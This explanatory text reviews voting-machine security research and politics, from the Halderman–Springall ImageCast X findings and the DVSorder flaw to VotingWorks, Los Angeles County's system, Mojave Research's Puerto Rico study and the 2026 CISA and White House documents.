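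Halderman and Springall found weaknesses in almost every part of the machine that an attacker could reach. One of them, as CBN quoted Halderman explaining, let an attacker forge a technician's card and use it to change the machine's software. The altered software could mark ballots that didn't match voters' choices, or reveal how people had voted. In 2003, the Hopkins researchers had described counterfeit administrator cards for Diebold's touchscreen, but those cards only let an attacker see partial results or close the polls.

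Most seriously, they found that a maliciously altered ballot definition file could make a voting machine run an attacker's program. County staff copy these files to every machine before an election, so someone who controlled the county's central computer could infect every touchscreen in the county without going near them. California's reviewers had found in 2007 that malicious code could spread through Diebold's system in the same way, on memory cards.

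Judge Amy Totenberg agreed in February 2022 to let the experts share the sealed report with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps states protect election systems. In an advisory published on June 3, CISA (2022) said an attacker would need physical access to individual machines, access to the county's election management system, or a way to change files before staff loaded them. These conditions exclude most voters and hackers, but not election workers, contractors or an intruder on the central computer.

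The Election Assistance Commission reviewed the same evidence. In its reply, the EAC (2022) noted the nine vulnerabilities CISA had listed and agreed with the suggested precautions, most of which it regarded as ordinary good practice. It also said it had found no violation of the federal guidelines. That was probably meant to reassure, but it means a machine could have all nine flaws and still meet the certification rules.

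### How Dominion, MITRE and Georgia answered

Dominion called its machines "accurate and secure" in a statement to Fortune (2022) and complained that people spreading false stories about the 2020 election had maligned them. Halderman agreed that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in that election. He had looked for ways to compromise the machine but had not investigated whether anyone had already done so.

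Dominion also commissioned a review from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. MITRE (2023) assessed six attacks under the conditions of a real Georgia election. It judged that five could not be scaled up because each would affect a "statistically insignificant number of votes" on one device at a time. The sixth could spread, but MITRE considered it infeasible because an attacker would need access to Dominion's software and hardware, which officials controlled. MITRE had no evidence that anyone had tried any of the attacks.

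The point about scale is a good one for statewide races. If a machine prints 300 ballots on election day and a malicious program changes 60 of them, the margin shifts by 120 votes. Biden won Georgia by just under 12,000 votes, so an attacker would have had to reach about a hundred machines one by one without being caught. But one machine might be enough to change the result of a county commissioner race.

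MITRE's analysis of the sixth attack was weaker because it assumed that access controls worked. In January 2021, local officials in Coffee County, Georgia, had let specialists hired by Trump's allies into the election office that was supposed to guard Dominion's software, and the specialists copied it. Dominion had lost control of its secret code, as Diebold had before it, and copies circulated among people who wanted to prove that the election had been stolen.

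MITRE added that audits could detect the five attacks that changed a ballot's QR code, but this is true only where officials check the printed text.

Dominion wrote a corrected version of the software, and the EAC certified it in March 2023. Georgia decided not to install it before the 2024 presidential election because technicians would have had to update tens of thousands of machines. Maryland also had a practical reason when it declined to install Microsoft's patches in 2004. But Georgia had already had the sealed report for almost two years when it made that decision. Once the report became public, attackers could read about the flaws that officials had chosen to leave in place for another election.

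### DVSorder

In October 2022 Halderman and Springall, with Braden Crimmins and Dhanya Narayanan of the University of Michigan, disclosed a flaw they called DVSorder in two Dominion scanners, the ImageCast Precinct and the ImageCast Evolution. Parts of 21 states used these scanners.

Many counties now publish a record of how the scanner read each ballot, so outsiders can add up the votes themselves. The records carry no names, and Dominion's scanners gave each one a number that looked random, to hide the order in which people had voted. But the scanners produced these numbers with a linear congruential generator, the same kind of predictable formula Diebold's programmers had used. Anyone who understood the formula could put the published records back in order. A person who remembered being right behind a neighbor in line could then find the neighbor's ballot.

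Kohno and colleagues had criticized this mistake in 2003, but it was easier to exploit in 2022. A snoop at a Diebold polling place would have needed both the machine's stored records and the key to decrypt them, but some counties had posted the records from their Dominion scanners online. Dominion had apparently written its scanner software independently, so its engineers probably repeated the mistake without copying Diebold's code.

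DVSorder could not change any votes. Counties could protect their voters by removing or replacing the numbers before publishing the records, and Dominion corrected the formula in a later version. The flaw complicates the case for openness, because publishing ballot records lets the public check a count but can also expose voters if the software doesn't hide their identities well.

| Weakness | Diebold | Dominion |
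|---|---|---|
| Forged cards | Voter and administrator cards, 2003 | Technician cards for the ImageCast X |
| Election files that could carry malicious code | Memory cards, 2005 to 2007 | Ballot definitions for the ImageCast X |
| Recoverable order of votes | Touchscreen, 2003, with an incomplete repair by 2007 | Two models of scanner, 2022 |
| Evidence if the software cheats | None on the paperless AccuVote-TS | A paper ballot, although the ImageCast X prints it |

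The last row shows the main improvement. Dominion's customers used closed software with several of the old faults, but they could compare its results with paper records.

### Testing by invitation

Vendors became somewhat more willing to hear from outsiders. In August 2020, ES&S adopted a policy for how researchers could report flaws in the company's own networks and websites. In September 2023, ES&S, Hart InterCivic and a smaller maker, Unisyn, let a group of vetted researchers test new voting equipment for a few days at an event organized by an information-sharing association for technology companies.

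This was progress, since Felten's group had challenged Diebold to do something similar in 2006. But the companies chose which products to bring, and the researchers had only a few days and had agreed to let the companies repair flaws before publishing anything. A federal judge had ordered access for the ImageCast X study, so it did not depend on an invitation.

### VotingWorks

VotingWorks publishes the source code of its voting system under an open-source license. Counties in Mississippi started using its machines years before the system had federal approval, and New Hampshire tried the scanner in three small towns in November 2022. The system received federal certification in September 2026 under VVSG 2.0, the 2021 guidelines. *Election integrity requires free software* (Kooyman, 2026) reports that voters in both states had VotingWorks machines for that November's midterm elections, and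 that the machines counted paper ballots without an internet connection.

Kooyman wrote for the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for programs that anyone may study, change and share. She argued that the guidelines' requirement for auditable elections amounts to a call for free software. The guidelines do not require free software. The other three systems certified under them by October 2026 had closed code, and a county can audit the paper ballots from any of the three.

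Ben Adida, who heads VotingWorks, made the better argument that developers who publish their code have to design a system that stays secure when attackers can read it. He said that keeping a design secret only prevents "all the good guys from helping you make it better". His claim that attackers "always know how to get in" is too strong, since California's specialists needed Diebold's source code to find the faults in its AccuBasic interpreter. But attackers can get closed code in several ways, as when people copied Dominion's software in Georgia.

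An outsider can read VotingWorks's program, see what changed between versions, compile it and run it with test ballots. To do the same with Liberty Vote's software, they would have to persuade the company, work for a state or obtain a court order. In either case, the outsider alone cannot confirm what a machine in a polling place is running. New Hampshire towns that replaced an AccuVote-OS with a VotingWorks scanner therefore gained a program they could inspect, but they needed hand checks of the ballots as much as before.

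### Los Angeles County's own system

Los Angeles County has more registered voters than most states. Its election office spent about a decade designing its own system, called Voting Solutions for All People, because officials thought no commercial product suited so large a county. The county owns the design, and Smartmatic built the machines under contract. Voters first used them countywide in the March 2020 primary. The machine has a touchscreen with audio and other aids, and prints a paper ballot that staff count centrally.

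Public ownership gave the county control over repairs and new features, which Alameda County never had over its Diebold software. County officials had said for years that they intended to share the software, but they had not published the code when the machines went into use. California's testers had found security faults, and the state approved the system on the condition that the county correct some of them.

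Voters waited in long lines at the first election, largely because of trouble with the tablets that poll workers used to check them in. Outsiders who wanted to examine the voting program had about as much access as a private vendor would have given them. A public body can keep software as secret as a company can, so a county that wants outside scrutiny needs to have its software published as well as own it.

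### Mojave Research and the machines from Puerto Rico

In the spring of 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American spy agencies, took voting machines and copies of their data from Puerto Rico. The island used Dominion's ImageCast Precinct scanners. After the 2024 primaries, its election commission found hundreds of discrepancies in the vote totals and considered ending its contract with Dominion. There were also allegations that Venezuela had hacked the machines. According to The Jerusalem Post, the ODNI confirmed its investigation but denied a link to Venezuela and said it was interested in the system's vulnerabilities.

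The ODNI gave the analysis to Mojave Research, a small cybersecurity firm that had never tested election systems. Lyngaas reported in *When they didn't find fraud while testing a voting machine* that the firm did the work in six weeks in its chief executive's basement in Virginia and submitted a report in July 2025. The government did not publish the report, but Mojave's executives described the findings in August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

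Mojave had found at least a dozen serious vulnerabilities in the commercial software on the system, and its testers exploited five of them. None was new, and fixes had been available, in some cases well before the election. Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* reports that the firm also found reused passwords, passwords written into the software, disabled firewalls, and badly implemented encryption. Active cellular modems gave an attacker another way into software that officials thought was isolated. RABA had reported missing patches on Maryland's central computer in 2004, and SAIC had found that computer on a network although Diebold said it was isolated.

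"We did not find evidence that those weaknesses were actively exploited," said Manbir Gulati, the firm's chief technology officer. He said the firm had found no evidence of altered votes either. Jason Wareham, the chief executive, called the report preliminary. He had wanted another six months to a year to examine the data. Mojave's result does not support claims of interference, but it does not disprove them, because six weeks may be too short to rule out a careful intruder.

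The study covered one system from one manufacturer in one place. Gulati suspected that other companies' machines had similar problems but had not examined enough of them to know. Latest News Todays' *Tulsi Gabbard's office examined voting machines in Puerto Rico* reported that Mark Lindeman of Verified Voting, a nonprofit that promotes paper ballots and audits, doubted from the ODNI's public statement that the office had discovered anything important. CISA and independent experts had already described several of the same weaknesses. But the Mojave findings, which came out after that statement, were more specific, and old flaws still matter if the software hasn't been patched.

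Liberty Vote said it had not received the report and could not comment on it. Gulati said Mojave had been talking to the company, which did not plan to make changes before November 2026.

### How Mojave's work ended

Officials had at first wanted to expand the project. Wareham told Defense One that they asked him to increase the team from about 10 people to about 60, and Gulati said the firm had received money for equipment to study more systems. In October 2025, the ODNI issued a stop-work order.

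The ODNI said the contract ended because Mojave had completed its analysis, but Wareham believed the firm lost the work partly because it would not say that Trump had won in 2020. In a sworn declaration that Lyngaas reviewed, Wareham described meetings with Kurt Olsen, a lawyer who had challenged the 2020 result and advised Trump. Wareham wrote that he had asked for evidence behind Olsen's claims and received "little to nothing". He also had to submit financial records to refute a rumor that the billionaire George Soros was funding the company. An ODNI official told him the rumor came from Olsen, who did not answer reporters' questions.

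Wareham admitted that he had no direct proof of who ordered the work to stop. His declaration and the e-mailed order support parts of his account, but he had a business interest in the contract. He and Gulati did not accuse the ODNI staff they worked with of asking them to change their findings.

Olsen had also wanted the Commerce Department to consider declaring components of Dominion's machines a risk to national security, which could have led to a ban on equipment used in more than half the states, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Mojave recommended a narrower response, an emergency plan that would force states to update their software immediately. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in June 2026 that nobody had carried out the plan.

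The ODNI wrote a second report on voting machines, based on public and classified information. It warned about outdated software and machines that could connect to the internet, but did not claim that anyone had changed votes. Banco, Stewart and Landay (2026) reported in *White House delays release of US voting machine study as midterms near* that White House officials held it back for months. Some worried that it would discourage voters, particularly Republicans, while others thought it did too little to support Trump's claims about 2020. ODNI officials had urged the White House in late 2025 to begin repairs in time for the midterms. The delay was political, whereas Diebold had kept reports of flaws secret to protect a product, but both left election offices with less time to make repairs.

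### The request to CISA

Political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security had similarly approached CISA a few months into Trump's second term. They asked the agency to secretly acquire a voting machine and hack it, according to a ProPublica investigation by Mannix and Clark (2026), republished as *Trump appointees asked a federal cybersecurity agency to secretly hack a voting machine*. Collins (2026) wrote in a summary, *Trump officials asked CISA to secretly hack a voting machine*, that the agency was not to disclose any vulnerabilities it found. The request shocked CISA's staff, who feared that the appointees were drawing them into political interference.

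Testing a machine without the vendor's help is legitimate, since a vendor that chooses the sample can choose a good one. The Princeton researchers got their machine from a private owner. The secrecy about the results is harder to defend. If CISA found a flaw and told nobody, the manufacturer could not fix it and counties could not guard against it. The few officials who knew could also reveal it when it suited them, perhaps after an election they had lost.

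### The documents released in July 2026

On July 16, 2026, Trump gave a televised address on election security, and the White House published intelligence documents and a CISA report. On its page *Election Integrity*, the White House said the documents proved the voting machines were "extremely exposed to attack".

CISA's report drew on work from 2019 to 2024. Its teams tried to break into state and local networks at the owners' invitation, and examined vendors' software with the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research center. Free Speech For People (2026), a group that campaigns for better election security, quoted the report as saying that in several cases the testers took full control of a network within hours or days. CISA also found that some election systems were not properly separated from ordinary office networks.

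The report also described how certification delays repairs. Some states forbid patches for months before an election, so known flaws "persist for months or years" on systems in use, according to passages quoted in The Washington Times' *CISA warnings expose America's election security gaps*. The article is an opinion piece by a critic of the machines, but its complaint matches what voting-machine makers and independent researchers had said since 2006. A freeze protects counties from untested last-minute changes, but attackers can also use it to predict how long a published flaw will stay open.

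An intruder who controlled a county's office network might reach the sign-in records, the website or the computer that adds up the results, depending on how the county has connected them, but would still have to change the totals without creating a mismatch with the paper. In January 2020 the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the spy agencies, judged that vote-counting systems "would be difficult to manipulate on a wide enough scale" to compromise an election. It thought audits and paper trails would very likely uncover such an attempt. In an August 2020 report, it accepted that someone could manipulate machines in one locality. These passages appear in The Pulse of NH's *Declassified documents touted by Trump say election systems 'would be difficult to manipulate'* (2026).

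The White House also pointed to reports that Venezuela's government had developed ways to alter votes in its own elections without being caught by an audit. In its June 2026 assessment, the CIA could not confirm that Venezuela's government had carried out large-scale electronic fraud in any particular election. The CIA also said that the method relied partly on controlling every stage of the voting, and that neither Venezuela nor Smartmatic had that control in another country. An American county that keeps its own paper ballots and lets both parties watch the audit does not give a foreign government or a vendor that control.

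The documents therefore contained good evidence of weak security but no evidence that anyone had changed the 2020 result. Verified Voting (2026) called the president's claims false and misleading, and cited certified equipment and paper ballots as safeguards. Free Speech For People agreed about 2020 but argued that the false story of a stolen election had led to another false claim in response, that American elections were adequately secured. Officials who have spent years refuting invented frauds may well be reluctant to discuss real flaws. Lyngaas wrote that election security research had become fraught after 2020 because conspiracy theorists tend to equate software bugs with voter fraud.

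In the report, CISA advised acknowledging incidents openly and explaining the repairs. The agency published a plan for securing election infrastructure around September 24, 2026, 40 days before the midterms. Election officials said this was too late, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026).
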